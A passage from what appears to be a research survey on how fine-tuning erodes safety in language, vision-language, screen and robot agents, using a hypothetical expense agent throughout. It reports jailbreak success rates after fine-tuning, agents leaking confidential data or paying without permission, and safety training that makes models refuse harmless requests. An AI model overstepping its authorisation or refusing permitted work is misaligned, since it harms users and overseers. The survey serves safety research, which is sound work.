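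The three methods that store safety examples did best. EWC protected refusals poorly on mathematics and cut the coding score by more than half. This may be partly because EWC tends to underestimate the importance of the weights behind very confident behaviour.

Alssum and colleagues recommend DER (dark experience replay). The output scores it saves are the numbers that the aligned model converts into probabilities for the next token. Training minimises

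loss on the customer's data + λ · average over stored examples of ‖ f(x) − z ‖²

where f(x) stands for the current model's scores, z for the saved ones, and λ for the strength of the protection. Suppose the aligned model gave the first word of a refusal a score of 5 and the first word of a compliant answer a score of 1. If these were the only options, it would refuse 98% of the time. If new training moves both scores to 3, the chance of refusing falls to 50% and the penalty is (3 − 5)² + (3 − 1)² = 8. The penalty pulls the scores back towards 5 and 1 but no further, whereas training on the written refusal would keep making it more probable. The saved scores also preserve how the aligned model ranked all the alternatives.

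Storing the aligned model's scores for every token in the vocabulary takes more space than storing the refusals as text. With LLaMA2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 250 refusals of 100 tokens each produce 800 million scores, or about 1.6 gigabytes at two bytes per score. A provider could instead keep a frozen copy of the aligned model and recompute the scores when needed.

On harmless data, DER had no clear advantage over A-GEM, which had a similarly low attack success rate and did at least as well on every customer task. DER's advantage appeared when the team replaced 10% of the customer's data with harmful examples.

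| Method | Mathematics | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 76.7 / 22.4 | 78.3 / 94.5 | 86.9 / 20.1 |
| DER | 2.3 / 20.8 | 5.9 / 94.3 | 1.7 / 19.5 |
| A-GEM | 16.6 / 20.6 | 15.0 / 94.6 | 6.8 / 17.7 |
| LwF | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.3 |
| Lisa | 1.8 / 20.0 | 6.6 / 95.1 | 1.2 / 17.1 |
| SafeInstr | 5.8 / 21.4 | 6.4 / 94.7 | 7.2 / 19.5 |
| SafeLoRA | 24.4 / 23.0 | 72.4 / 94.7 | 35.5 / 18.3 |

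Lisa, SafeInstr and SafeLoRA are earlier methods for preserving safety during fine-tuning. Lisa had a slightly lower attack success rate than DER on two of the three tasks, so the argument for DER depends on its overall balance. When 30% of the mathematics data was harmful, DER had the lowest attack success rate, at 4.8%, compared with 7.1% for Lisa and 59.9% for LwF. With 10% harmful data, storing 50 examples instead of 250 raised DER's rate only from 2.3% to 3.5%. LwF's attack success rates in the two tables are identical on all three tasks, which is unlikely to be a coincidence, so its results with 10% harmful data need checking.

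The team repeated only the mathematics test on the other two model families. Compared with plain fine-tuning, DER lowered the attack success rate from 83.7% to 7.1% on Mistral-7B and from 78.8% to 4.0% on Gemma-2B. All three models were small and already old when the study appeared. After plain fine-tuning, LLaMA2 solved only a quarter of the school mathematics problems, so its results are a poor guide to how a capable agent would behave. The study provides good evidence that a few stored safety examples can help, but only weak evidence of how many a current model would need.

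### Safety loss in models that see

Developers often build a vision-language model by adding an image encoder to a language model and training the combined model on images with text. In *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow* (Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues, 2024), three such models were all easier to jailbreak than the language models they were built on.

Adding vision to a language model can weaken its safety even when harmful content is filtered out of the training data. In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) filtered out unsafe text and images before adding vision to Llama-2-Chat 7B. The attack success rate on text still rose from 10.4% to 54.4%, and on tests with images it was 96.2%. The refusal rate for harmless requests that merely sounded risky also fell, from 68.0% to 19.6%, so part of the change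 was a general decline in refusing.

The team also trained a related model, Tulu-2-VL, on safety comparisons with DPO. Training on comparisons of text answers lowered the success rate of attacks on the model from 64.7% to 40.9% on text, but only from 95.4% to 90.8% on images. Training on comparisons that included images lowered it to 19.5% on text and 14.0% on images. A developer who wants a multimodal agent to refuse harmful requests on screen will probably need safety examples that include screenshots.

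A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests with images can lose this ability when it is trained on new visual tasks. Wang, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonious Parameter Adaptation in Continual Visual Instruction Tuning for Safety-Aligned MLLMs*, trained a safety-aligned LLaVA-1.5-7B on six harmless datasets in turn, including driving scenes, science questions and text in photographs. The average attack success rate rose from 2.9% to 42.6%. It was 42.4% when they trained with EWC and 31.1% with replay.

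The team's own method, HPA, edits the weights after each task:

1. It estimates how much each column of weights matters to safety and to the new task, using eight safety examples and 128 task examples.
2. It restores the old values of between 5% and 15% of the columns, choosing those that matter most to safety and giving some weight to what the new task needs.
3. In the remaining columns, it removes the part of the update that points along the old weights.

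With HPA, the final attack success rate was 4.8%, and the average task score was 75.7, compared with 65.7 for plain sequential training. Safe Delta, an earlier method for text models, came close, with 5.0% and 73.3. HPA doesn't need the original safety data, because the aligned model writes the safe answers for the eight examples. However, two of the three safety tests came from VLGuard, a dataset the team had also used for the initial safety training, so HPA might protect less well against unfamiliar kinds of harm.

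Safety tests need to include images as well as text. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) trained a small Gemma model on harmful conversations about images. In one configuration, an AI judge scored the model's misbehaviour at 1.2 out of 100 on text prompts and 39.1 on prompts with images. A developer who tested this model only on text could have missed the damage, though harmless training may not produce such a large gap.

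### When protection makes the model refuse too much

Making a model refuse more requests of every kind is an easy way to stop it from complying with harmful ones, but it also lowers performance on harmless tasks. When Hahm and colleagues forced their fine-tuned Llama agent to begin each response with "I can't", it refused every harmful web task, but its success rate fell from 22.4% to 10.3% on harmless web tasks and from 84.3% to 46.8% on harmless coding tasks. They then searched automatically for opening phrases that scored well on both refusals and ordinary tasks. These phrases raised refusals of harmful web tasks by about 68 percentage points on average and lowered task performance by 1.8%.

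Extra safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Lee, Kim and colleagues added a round of safety fine-tuning after training their model to process images. The attack success rate fell below 1% on both text and images, but the model refused 73.2% of the harmless requests that sounded risky. They instead recommend averaging the weights of a safety-tuned model and a model with strong visual skills.

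More recent results vary widely. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that safety fine-tuning of Qwen3-VL-8B raised the refusal rate on harmless requests from 15.3% to 24.7%. It also cites an experiment by Rong and colleagues in which training a related model on VLGuard raised that rate from 21% to 95%.

In the tests with harmful customer data, models trained with DER refused between 8.9% and 16.1% of harmless requests, while models trained with plain fine-tuning refused about 1%. Alssum and colleagues give no rate for the aligned model before the customer's training, so it may already have refused harmless requests about as often as the DER models did. DER's stored examples were all harmful requests. Adding some harmless requests that resemble harmful ones from the original safety training might reduce unnecessary refusals, but this would need testing.

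These percentages overstate the problem in daily use because the test requests were chosen to look suspicious. If 5% of the expense agent's requests looked suspicious and it wrongly refused 14% of those, it would refuse 7 legitimate requests in every 1,000. That could still outnumber the harmful requests it blocks.

### Refusals and limits on action

An agent can refuse every harmful request and still do things it has no permission to do. For example, the expense agent should carry out a legitimate request to renew a software licence, but it should ask before it pays. Such limits depend on what the user has authorised rather than what the user wants, and standard refusal tests don't measure whether the agent respects them.

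*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) sets out rules for judging whether an agent has overstepped. An action is acceptable if the user authorised it beforehand or at the time, but approval does not apply to earlier actions. In one example, a developer asks an agent how to publish a new version of a program. The agent may explain the procedure, but publishing it would be a severe violation.

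*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) provides the closest available test of how task training affects such limits. In a staged scenario, Llama 3.3 70B leaked confidential information in 4.6% of runs before fine-tuning and in 15.5% after fine-tuning on harmless recordings of tool use. This suggests harmless task data can make a fairly large model more likely to overstep its authority. But the scenario gave the model a goal that encouraged leaking, which is very different from an ordinary purchase. No known study has measured how often an agent asks for permission before and after it learns a new task.

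Methods that protect refusals may not carry over to agents. Constraining the first few tokens of an answer would do little to stop the expense agent from paying without permission, because it may reach the payment button only after 39 other actions. The new training could also make this failure more likely, since the agent correctly submits hundreds of expense claims without asking and could learn to do the same with payments.

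DER could in principle address this if the developer stored payment screens instead of harmful requests. For each screen, the developer would save the old agent's scores for the possible next actions, and training would keep the new agent's scores close to them. The stored set should also include claim forms that the agent ought to submit without asking, or the agent may start to ask about everything. Nobody has tested DER this way.

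For actions as serious as payments, the developer can also enforce the limit in software. For the expense agent, the payment system could reject any transfer that the user had not confirmed in a separate window, and fine-tuning the agent would not change that rule. Such enforcement is not yet routine in commercial products. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) describes tests of five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot let users mark a permission as always allowed, blocked or needing approval, but the testers found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode.

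## Models that read images, operate screens and control robots

The expense agent can ask before it pays only if it recognises that it is about to pay. It also has to find the payment button in a screenshot, understand what the button does and move the pointer accurately. An update can damage any of these abilities, so a failure to ask can have several causes. Most experiments on multimodal agents measure whether an agent keeps its skills, and there is much less evidence about whether it keeps its preferences.

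### Learning from whole runs

A single label covers a whole run, and DPO gives every action in it the same weight. If both runs contain the same action on the same screen, the two updates to that action cancel. DPO raises the probability of every other action in the preferred run and lowers that of every other action in the rejected run, whether or not the action affected the label.

Suppose one run of the expense agent asks and another pays, and the two also differ in 39 accidental ways that don't matter, such as scrolling instead of using the search box. If each comparison shifts every habit by one unit, 25 comparisons move the important habit 25 units in the right direction. Each irrelevant habit drifts about 5 units in a random direction, and the 39 drifts together amount to about 31 units (5 × √39), which is more than the important habit has moved. After 400 comparisons, the important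 habit has moved 400 units, and the irrelevant drifts together amount to about 125.

These numbers are only illustrative, since real habits overlap, but they show why a few comparisons of long runs could disturb old behaviour as well as teach the new one slowly. Starting both runs from the same decision point, as Thomson Reuters did, removes most accidental differences. Collecting a preference for every step instead locates the mistake but requires many more judgements. *GRAPE* (2024), a method for training robots on preferences, compares whole trajectories and uses step-by-step DPO as a baseline.

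Comparing runs also takes longer than comparing short texts. A labeller can skim two paragraphs, but skimming a recording could miss the decisive action, which may last a second and come at the end. Watching two 40-second recordings takes 80 seconds, so a labeller can make at most 45 comparisons an hour, even without taking any time to decide.

The same behaviour can also look very different in a new place. The expense agent learned to stop at an orange "Buy now" button in the online shop. In the expense program, the equivalent is a grey "Release" menu item. An accountant recognises both as payments, but the two screenshots have almost nothing in common. A robot has the same problem in another room or under different lighting. A stored comparison therefore protects a preference most directly on the screens or in the rooms it came from.

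### Missed button or lost preference

Suppose the expense agent used to ask before 95 of every 100 payments, and after the update it asks before only 60. The chance that it asks is roughly

P(asks) = P(recognises the payment) × P(asks, given that it recognises the payment)

Both 0.62 × 0.97 and 0.98 × 0.61 come to about 60%. In the first case, the agent presses "Release" because it mistakes the button for another way to submit a form. In the second, it knows it is paying and goes ahead without asking. New comparisons about asking would do little to solve the first problem, and teaching the agent what the buttons mean would do little to solve the second.

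The developer can tell these cases apart by saving some payment screens and running a few checks on each.

| Check | If the agent missed the button | If the agent lost the preference |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the agent what the button does | Wrong or vague answer | Correct answer |
| Add a written description of the screen and the button | It asks before paying | It still pays |
| Show it a payment page from the old online shop | It usually asks | It often pays |
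| Remind it to ask before every payment | It still pays | It probably asks |

The agent may also describe the button correctly but not use that knowledge when it acts. If it asks only when given the written description, it has probably become worse at acting on what it sees. Or the agent may decide to ask but click in the wrong place, which the software's log would show as a click just beside the intended button. No known study has validated these checks as a set, but they need only a few dozen saved screens and no new preference labels.

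Robot researchers have tested more directly where in a model forgetting occurs. Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, studied Pi0, which has a vision-language backbone that interprets the camera images and the instruction, and an action head that turns the result into movements. They saved the model after it learned one task and again after it learned the next. They then combined the backbone from each version with the action head from the other and tested both combinations on the first task.

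Both combinations did worse than the earlier model and better than the later one, so the loss involved both parts. The newer backbone lowered performance more than the newer action head in all four groups of tasks, and the drop was largest in the group with the most varied backgrounds. However, a combination can also fail because its parts no longer work together, even if neither has lost knowledge, so the result may reflect a mismatch between the parts as well as weaker perception.

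Much of the knowledge survived. When Liu, Kim and colleagues retrained Pi0 on an old task, starting from the newer backbone, it regained its earlier peak performance in 6% to 11% of the original training steps, while a small model without pretraining needed 33% to 187%. But they retrained on the task's full original dataset, which a developer who has deleted the old recordings could not do.

### φ-DPO: preference training without human preferences

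*φ-DPO* is the closest available test of DPO on a sequence of multimodal tasks. For each new task, it trains a vision-language model with the sum of two losses:

−log π(y⁺|x) − (1 − p)^γ · log p, with p = σ(β·m)

The input x is an image with an instruction, and m is the margin relative to the model from the previous round. The first term is ordinary supervised training on the correct answer. The second term is plain DPO when γ = 0. When γ = 2, the best value in the team's tests, the second term has the same formula as LifeAlign's focal loss, although LifeAlign measures the margin relative to the original model.

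The team added the factor (1 − p)^γ to deal with unbalanced data. In ScienceQA, one of their datasets, accuracy was much lower on topics with few examples, such as grammar, than on biology or physics. Suppose the expense agent trains on 950 pairs about forms and 50 about payments, and at some point the form pairs have a gap (β·m) of 2 while the payment pairs are still at 0. The payment pairs then supply about 18% of the total gradient under plain DPO and about 76% with γ = 2.

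This rebalancing begins only after the model has partly learned the common pairs. At the start of a round, the payment pairs supply 5% of the gradient under either loss. The loss also can't distinguish a rare pair from a mislabelled one, since both remain hard to fit.

The theory in *φ-DPO* supports the method less than it seems to. *φ-DPO* proves that the imbalance between groups vanishes as γ grows without limit, but this is because the gradients shrink to zero, and the paper acknowledges that a very large γ prevents learning. It also argues that a small DPO loss keeps the new model close to the old one. This is doubtful, because the loss on a pair is log 2 when the two models are identical and can fall below that only if they move apart.

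The preference pairs contrast correct answers with wrong ones instead of recording human preferences. The preferred answer is the benchmark's reference answer. To produce the rejected one, the team gave a language model the question and the correct answer and told it to write something plausible but wrong. People then checked that the rejected answers were worse. The paper calls these answers "forgotten", but they did not come from a model that had forgotten the task. The experiments therefore test whether a model retains its skill at a task, but they can't show whether it would retain a preference between two workable behaviours, such as asking and simply paying.

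The main tests used the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 with a LoRA adapter on three benchmarks. CoIN has eight tasks, including answering science questions, recognising objects, locating them in a picture and reading text on book covers. MLLM-CL Domain goes through five subject areas in turn, and MLLM-CL Ability goes through four kinds of skill. The table gives the average percentage accuracy on all tasks at the end of training.

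| Benchmark | Plain sequential training | Best earlier method | φ-DPO | Backward transfer of φ-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoIN | 47.31 | 62.82 (HiDe) | 68.86 | – |
| MLLM-CL Domain: satellite images, medicine, driving, science, finance | 53.00 | 69.63 (MR-LoRA) | 74.00 | −0.37 |
| MLLM-CL Ability: reading text, mathematics and logic, visual perception, operating a screen | 36.41 | 41.88 (MR-LoRA) | 45.31 | −0.31 |

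φ-DPO finished first on all three but did not forget least. MR-LoRA, which uses a routing strategy with LoRA, had a backward transfer of −0.01 on Domain and −0.02 on Ability. φ-DPO overtook it by learning each new task better, with an average of 74.29 on Domain just after learning, compared with 69.64. On CoIN, more than half of its lead over HiDe came from a single object-recognition task, on which it scored 95.61 to HiDe's 69.28.

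Comparing methods within the same training setup gives a clearer idea of what the loss contributes. On Domain, ordinary knowledge distillation, which trains the new model to match the old one's outputs, ended at 69.21 with a backward transfer of −2.71. Plain DPO ended at 71.74 and −1.33, and φ-DPO at 74.00 and −0.37. Raising γ to 5 brought forgetting back to nearly the level of plain DPO, so good results depend on tuning γ, which may be difficult for a developer with few labels.

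The screen task in MLLM-CL Ability is the part most relevant to the expense agent, but it provides little evidence. Accuracy on it rose from 10.00 before training to 35.00 with φ-DPO and 32.50 with plain LoRA. It is also last in the paper's list of four tasks. If the team trained in that order, no later task could have made the model forget how to operate a screen.

### Screen agents that learn one application after another

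Several groups began to study this problem directly in 2026. *CGL* (2026) introduces AndroidControl-CL, a benchmark that divides screen tasks into groups for an agent to learn in sequence, as if its software kept changing. The paper reports that agents often get much worse at earlier tasks as they learn a series of applications. Its method measures how much new learning conflicts with old skills and then corrects the gradients, an idea related to GEM. The paper reports that this improves both adaptation and retention.

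*GUI-AC* (2026) studies how changes in the kind of application or the screen resolution affect grounding, which means finding the place on the screen that an instruction refers to. Resolution matters if an agent gives its clicks in pixels, because a click 640 pixels from the left edge lands in the middle of a screen 1,280 pixels wide but a quarter of the way across one 2,560 pixels wide. The paper considers reinforcement learning naturally suited to continual learning but finds that grounding still becomes unstable after repeated changes. It therefore adjusts how strongly the agent learns from each reward and how far one training step can change its behaviour. *Selective Knowledge Control for Continual GUI Agent Learning over Application Streams* (2026) also addresses agents that learn one application after another.

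This research helps an agent find the button it missed. It would not by itself restore a lost preference, and it could make the consequences worse. For example, an expense agent that no longer asks before making payments will more reliably pay without approval if it gets better at finding the button.

### Do robot models resist forgetting?

Robot experiments give more detailed figures, but two of the main studies seem to disagree about how much models forget. Liu, Kim and colleagues conclude that pretrained vision-language-action models forget surprisingly little. Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, report severe forgetting on real robots.

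The first study used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with groups of ten tasks in which a robot arm handles objects. The team trained Pi0 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 to imitate demonstrations of the tasks in each group, one task after another. They stored 1,000 recorded moments from each old task, about 20% of its data, and replayed them during later training. They measured forgetting as the drop in success on a task after the robot had learned it, averaged over the later stages of training. Across the four groups, average forgetting was 2.7 percentage points for GR00T and −1.6 for Pi0, so Pi0 improved slightly on old tasks. Three smaller models without pretraining lost between 12.7 and 24.5 points.

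Both large models needed replay to achieve this. When Liu, Kim and colleagues left it out in two of the groups, scores on old tasks fell by 56 to 76 points. EWC, which penalizes changes to important weights, made little difference. With 2% of the old data, the large models lost about 10 to 20 points and the smaller ones 40 to 50. With 0.2%, all of them forgot nearly everything.

Zhu and colleagues worked with two real robot arms and π0.5, a successor to Pi0 with about 2.7 billion parameters. They recorded 500 demonstrations for each of five single-arm tasks, such as hanging a cup and folding a towel, and 300 for each of five two-arm tasks, such as folding a T-shirt. They then trained the robot on the five tasks in each set, one after another. The table gives average scores out of 100 after the last task.

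| Training | Single-arm score | Backward transfer | Two-arm score | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task after another, no replay | 31.4 | −81.0 | 38.3 | −68.6 |
| One task after another, with replay | 97.2 | +1.5 | 97.2 | +1.9 |
| All five tasks together | 82.6 | – | 83.2 | – |

These scores include partial credit for each step, so they are not success rates. A robot that grasps the cup, carries it to the rack and makes a proper attempt to hang it scores 75 even if the cup always falls. Under a similar rule, an expense agent that performs 39 of 40 actions correctly and then pays without permission would score 97.5.

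Replay did better than training on all five tasks together for the same number of steps, but the single-arm result depends heavily on one task. Joint training scored 33.3 on pressing a button, compared with 100 for replay, and that difference accounts for about 13 of the 15 points between their averages. Zhu and colleagues used a single random seed, so it is unclear whether joint training would do as badly on the button task again.

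### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The two papers' results are more similar than their titles suggest. In both, pretrained models lost most of their old skills without replay and kept nearly all of them with enough replay. The real robots may have forgotten somewhat more without replay, but the two teams measured forgetting differently. The remaining differences come from pretraining, the variety of the tasks and how each team stored old data.

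Liu, Kim and colleagues tested the effect of pretraining by comparing versions of Pi0 with the same architecture. With 20% replay, even a version with random starting weights forgot very little, but it learned less, with an average success rate of 66%, compared with 86% for the fully pretrained model. Pretraining reduced forgetting more when the team stored less data. Zhu and colleagues suspect that some of this advantage is an artefact, because standard benchmarks often appear in pretraining data. A model may therefore do well on a task because of its pretraining, rather than because it retained what it learned in the experiment.

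They also point out that tasks in a simulated benchmark resemble one another more than real tasks do. When their own robots learned a sequence of ten tasks that alternated between single-arm and two-arm work, the replay settings that had worked for each set of five no longer preserved the two-arm skills. They raised the share of training steps that used old data from 20% to 30%, and drew two-arm recordings twice as often as single-arm ones. After that, performance on old tasks fell by only 2.7 points on average.

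Percentages of stored data are also hard to compare between the studies. In the simulated tests, 0.2% meant ten separate moments from each task. Zhu and colleagues stored complete demonstrations and always kept at least one per task. Their smallest buffer was also nominally 0.2%, but it led to a loss of about 9 points on the single-arm tasks, far from total forgetting. A whole demonstration includes every stage of a task, while ten random moments may miss the grasp. This may explain part of the difference, though nobody has compared the two forms of storage directly. Storing complete runs, up to and including the payment page, would be sensible for the expense agent.

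The share of training steps that used data from old tasks mattered at least as much as the number of recordings the team kept. With the largest set of recordings, performance on old single-arm tasks fell 21.1 points when 5% of steps used old data and rose 1.5 points when 20% did. At 50%, performance on old tasks rose 8.7 points, but the robot learned new tasks less well.

### Keeping the meaning of an action fixed

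A robot can also seem to forget an earlier task when the scaling of its outputs changes. Developers usually rescale each joint's movements to a standard range, roughly −1 to 1, before training. If a joint moves between −10 and 10 degrees in the first task, an output of 0.5 means 5 degrees. If the developer recalculates the range for a task with movements between −40 and 40 degrees, the same output means 20 degrees. The robot would then overshoot on the first task even if the model's output had not changed.

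*FAN* (Hong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), from largely the same team as the real-robot study, addresses this by fixing the range before any training. The team calculates it from recordings of eight general movements that cover what the robot is likely to need. With the same kind of replay, this gave an average score of 95.3 over four sequences of real tasks, compared with 77.0 for the best alternative.

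That alternative was to fix the range using the first task, as Zhu and colleagues had done to get their scores of 97.2. When Hong and colleagues changed the order of the tasks, the scores fell to 45.7 for one arm and 68.0 for two. Backward transfer stayed close to zero, which means the robot had kept what it learned, but a narrow range from the first task left it unable to learn many of the later movements. The success of replay in the original experiment therefore depended partly on luck in which task came first.

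Even with a fixed range, the connection between an instruction and the right object can weaken. *Information-Theoretic Constraints for Continual Vision-Language-Action Alignment* (Zhao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's attention, at first focused on the cup or container in the instruction, spread to the background after the model learned a new task. The paper's method, Info-VLA, keeps a frozen copy of the earlier model and trains the new one to preserve the copy's relationships between images and words. On a sequence of long simulated tasks, with one stored demonstration per old task, average success was 78.7% with Info-VLA and 72.0% with replay alone. Attention and success changed together, but the attention maps don't establish that one caused the other.

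### Reinforcement learning for robots

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Lived Robots*, tested whether reinforcement learning reduces forgetting in robots, as *RL's Razor* had found mainly for language models. Their method, LifeLong-RFT, shows a model called NORA-Long a recorded moment from a demonstration and samples eight short sequences of movements. GRPO then reinforces the sequences with the highest rewards. The reward is

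0.7 · (share of action tokens that match the demonstration) + 0.3 · (closeness of the movement) + 0.1 · (valid format)

The robot doesn't have to carry out the sampled movements, which makes training cheaper and safer. But every situation comes from a recording, so the model never trains on the situations its own mistakes would lead to. The reward is closer to imitation than the success-or-failure reward in *RL's Razor*, so a robot that found another good way to hang a cup would score poorly.

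In each of the four LIBERO groups, the model first learned six tasks from 50 demonstrations each. It then learned four more, one at a time, from 10 demonstrations each, while replaying 5 stored demonstrations of every earlier task. On a real robot arm, it learned four tasks in turn from 20 demonstrations each, again with 5 per task kept for replay. The table gives forgetting in percentage points and the average success rate over the whole sequence in percent.

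| Tasks | Forgetting, supervised | Forgetting, LifeLong-RFT | Success, supervised | Success, LifeLong-RFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | 6.8 | 1.5 | 79.7 | 94.8 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 14.0 | 3.7 | 71.7 | 91.2 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 25.2 | 3.1 | 54.4 | 90.3 |
| LIBERO-Long | 17.3 | 12.8 | 47.3 | 64.5 |
| Four real tasks | 18.3 | 6.1 | 44.2 | 75.9 |

Reinforcement learning reduced forgetting in every case, but it helped least on the long tasks, which most resemble the expense agent's. It also improved learning of new tasks, so the model didn't forget less simply because it learned less. The choice of model had a large effect too. On LIBERO-Object, supervised training caused only 3.1 points of forgetting in a different model, OpenVLA-OFT.

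These results fit with the other two studies. The supervised models forgot a moderate amount with moderate replay, between the collapse without replay and the near-perfect retention with plenty of it. The results also suggest that a developer can combine replay with reinforcement learning, although Liu, Li and colleagues did not test their method without replay.

### Robots trained on preferences

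All these robots learned from demonstrations, and the tests measured whether they could still perform a task. A preference concerns how the robot performs the task, such as carrying a full cup slowly or keeping it away from a laptop. A robot could stop following such a preference and still complete every task.

*GRAPE* uses a LoRA adapter to train OpenVLA, an open robot model, on preferences between whole trajectories. It selects the preferred trajectories with a computed cost and can repeat the process for several rounds. Its experiments test whether the method beats supervised training, whether the selection and the repeated rounds help, what each part of the reward contributes, and whether the method can serve different objectives. They do not test whether a robot trained for one objective still meets it after training for another.

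NORA-1.5, a later robot model, has a version trained with DPO. In a comparison by Liu, Li and colleagues, that training raised its average success from 77.9% to 82.8% on simulated tasks for a Google robot, and from 94.5% to 95.0% on LIBERO. Preference training can therefore improve a robot's skill, but no known experiment has trained a robot on one set of preferences, then on another, and then retested it on the first.

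Developers can't fill this gap by assuming that robots forget preferences in the same way as skills. A robot that forgets how to grasp a cup fails visibly, and a program can often detect the failure. But if it forgets to carry the cup slowly, it still completes the task and may even finish sooner. Replaying complete demonstrations might protect both the skill and the preference, but only if the stored demonstrations show the preferred way of doing the task and the test checks for it.

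### Which combinations researchers have tested

The expense agent's developer faces a problem with four features: tasks arrive in sequence, people express preferences through comparisons, labels are few, and the model acts on what it sees. The table shows how some of the most relevant studies cover these features. A dash means the feature is not among the study's main aims.

| Study | Sequential tasks | Human comparisons | Few labels | Multimodal action |
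|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhandari and colleagues | Yes, two stages | Yes, in part | – | No, text |
| COPR | Yes, three tasks | Yes, in part | – | No, text |
| CRED | – | Yes, 25 people | Yes, six questions per task | Robot actions, but not from images |
| Yu and colleagues | – | Corrections instead | Yes, 1,400 corrections | Images, but no actions |
| *φ-DPO* | Yes | No, machine-written wrong answers | – | One screen task among 17 |
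| *CGL* | Yes | – | – | Yes, screens |
| *GUI-AC* | Yes | – | – | Yes, locating items on screens |
| Liu, Kim and colleagues | Yes | No, demonstrations | – | Yes, simulated robots |
| Zhu and colleagues | Yes | No, demonstrations | – | Yes, real robots |
| Liu, Li and colleagues | Yes | No, demonstrations | Yes, 10 to 20 demonstrations per new task | Yes, simulated and real robots |
| *GRAPE* | – | No, a computed cost | – | Yes, simulated and real robots |

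No known study covers all four features. No known study even uses successive sets of human comparisons to train an agent that acts from images, with or without plenty of labels. No study in the table combines sequential tasks with a small number of human comparisons, even for text. The work of Liu, Li and colleagues is the closest match for the expense agent and lacks only the human comparisons. A developer could start from that setup and replace its reward with one fitted to people's choices, but would then have to deal with errors in the learned reward model as well as the risk of forgetting.

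## Testing, releasing and correcting updates to an agent in use

Because no experiment matches the expense agent's case, its developer has to test each update to find out whether the agent still follows the preferences it learned earlier. Testing also uses up labels, and some failures appear only once people start using the new version. A careful developer therefore tests first, releases the update gradually and keeps a way to return to the previous version.

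### Deciding what must stay the same

Before training, the developer should write down which behaviours must persist and which may change. Otherwise a lower score on an old test could reflect either damage or a change the company asked for.

| Behaviour | After the update | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before paying a supplier | Must stay | A program reads the log in a test copy of the software |
| Refuses harmful requests | Must stay | Requests in text and in screenshots |
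| Asks before purchases of up to 50 euros | Must stop | The same log, with amounts just below and just above the limit |
| Picks the right cost category | Must improve | Comparison with an accountant's choices |
| Words its questions in a certain way | May change | People read a few examples |

For each important behaviour, the developer sets aside some comparisons and never trains on them. These comparisons stay useful for every later version, as long as the rule behind their labels still applies. But a developer who checks the same set after every training run will tend to keep settings that happen to suit those comparisons. To guard against this, the developer keeps a second set and uses it only just before a release.

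Held-out pairs test only how the model ranks recorded runs, so the developer also has to let the agent act on payment pages from both the old shop and the new expense program. A script can count how often the agent asks. Where no script can judge the result, people have to label new runs for every version.

### How many labels a test needs

In one of the experiments by Bhandari and colleagues, accuracy on the older preference fell from 67.0% to 61.4%. If a developer tests the old and new versions on separate random samples of n pairs each, the standard error of the difference is

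√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. With 200 pairs per sample, the standard error is 4.8 points, so the drop of 5.6 points is only 1.2 standard errors. Chance alone produces a gap that large about a quarter of the time. With 1,000 pairs per sample, the drop is 2.6 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance. Even then, about one test in four would miss a real drop of this size at the usual 5% significance level.

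Testing both versions on the same pairs can help, because the pairs on which they agree cancel out. Suppose that, of 200 pairs, the new version gets 18 wrong that the old one got right, and 7 right that the old one got wrong. The net loss is 11 pairs, or 5.5 percentage points. Its standard error is about √(18 + 7) = 5 pairs, so the drop is 2.2 standard errors. If the counts were 40 and 29, the net loss would be the same but would be only 1.3 standard errors. Reusing the pairs therefore helps most when the update changes few answers.

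A test that finds no significant loss is weak evidence that there was none. With two separate samples of 200, a result of exactly no change is still consistent with a loss of about 9 points. The developer should decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable, then collect enough pairs to rule out anything larger. Testing many behaviours also makes it more likely that some test will report a loss that didn't happen. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% false-alarm rate, testing 20 behaviours gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Any behaviour that fails therefore needs a second test on fresh examples.

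Rare failures take the most trials to rule out. If the agent pays without asking 1% of the time, it has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 independent trials without a failure (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). So even after 300 trials without a failure, the rate could still be about 1%, which would mean 20 unapproved payments a month at a company that makes 2,000 supplier payments a month. Lowering this upper limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. The trials also have to be independent, because running the agent 30 times on each of ten saved screens provides little evidence about how it will behave on an eleventh.

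### Releasing in stages

GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month for the Copilot feature that suggests a programmer's next edit. It tests each one offline, has its own staff use it, and then runs an A/B experiment in which some customers get the new version and others keep the old one. The expense agent's developer could follow the same order and start with 5% of payments.

Releasing an update to a small share of cases limits the harm it can do, but also how much the developer can learn about its failures. If the company makes 2,000 supplier payments a month and the updated agent handles 5% of them, that is 100 payments. An agent that fails on 1% of payments has a 37% chance of handling all 100 without a failure. The developer should therefore continue the small release until it has covered enough payments, rather than for a fixed number of days.

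Testing is useful only if the developer will act on a bad result, so it helps to decide beforehand which results would stop the release.

To be able to undo an update, the developer has to save the old weights together with the instructions, memory and software settings used with them. An old model that reads notes written by the updated model may behave differently from the version that passed the tests. Undoing an update also doesn't recover money the agent has already sent, so the payment system could hold each transfer for a day during the first weeks after the update.

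### Ratings, edits and accepted suggestions

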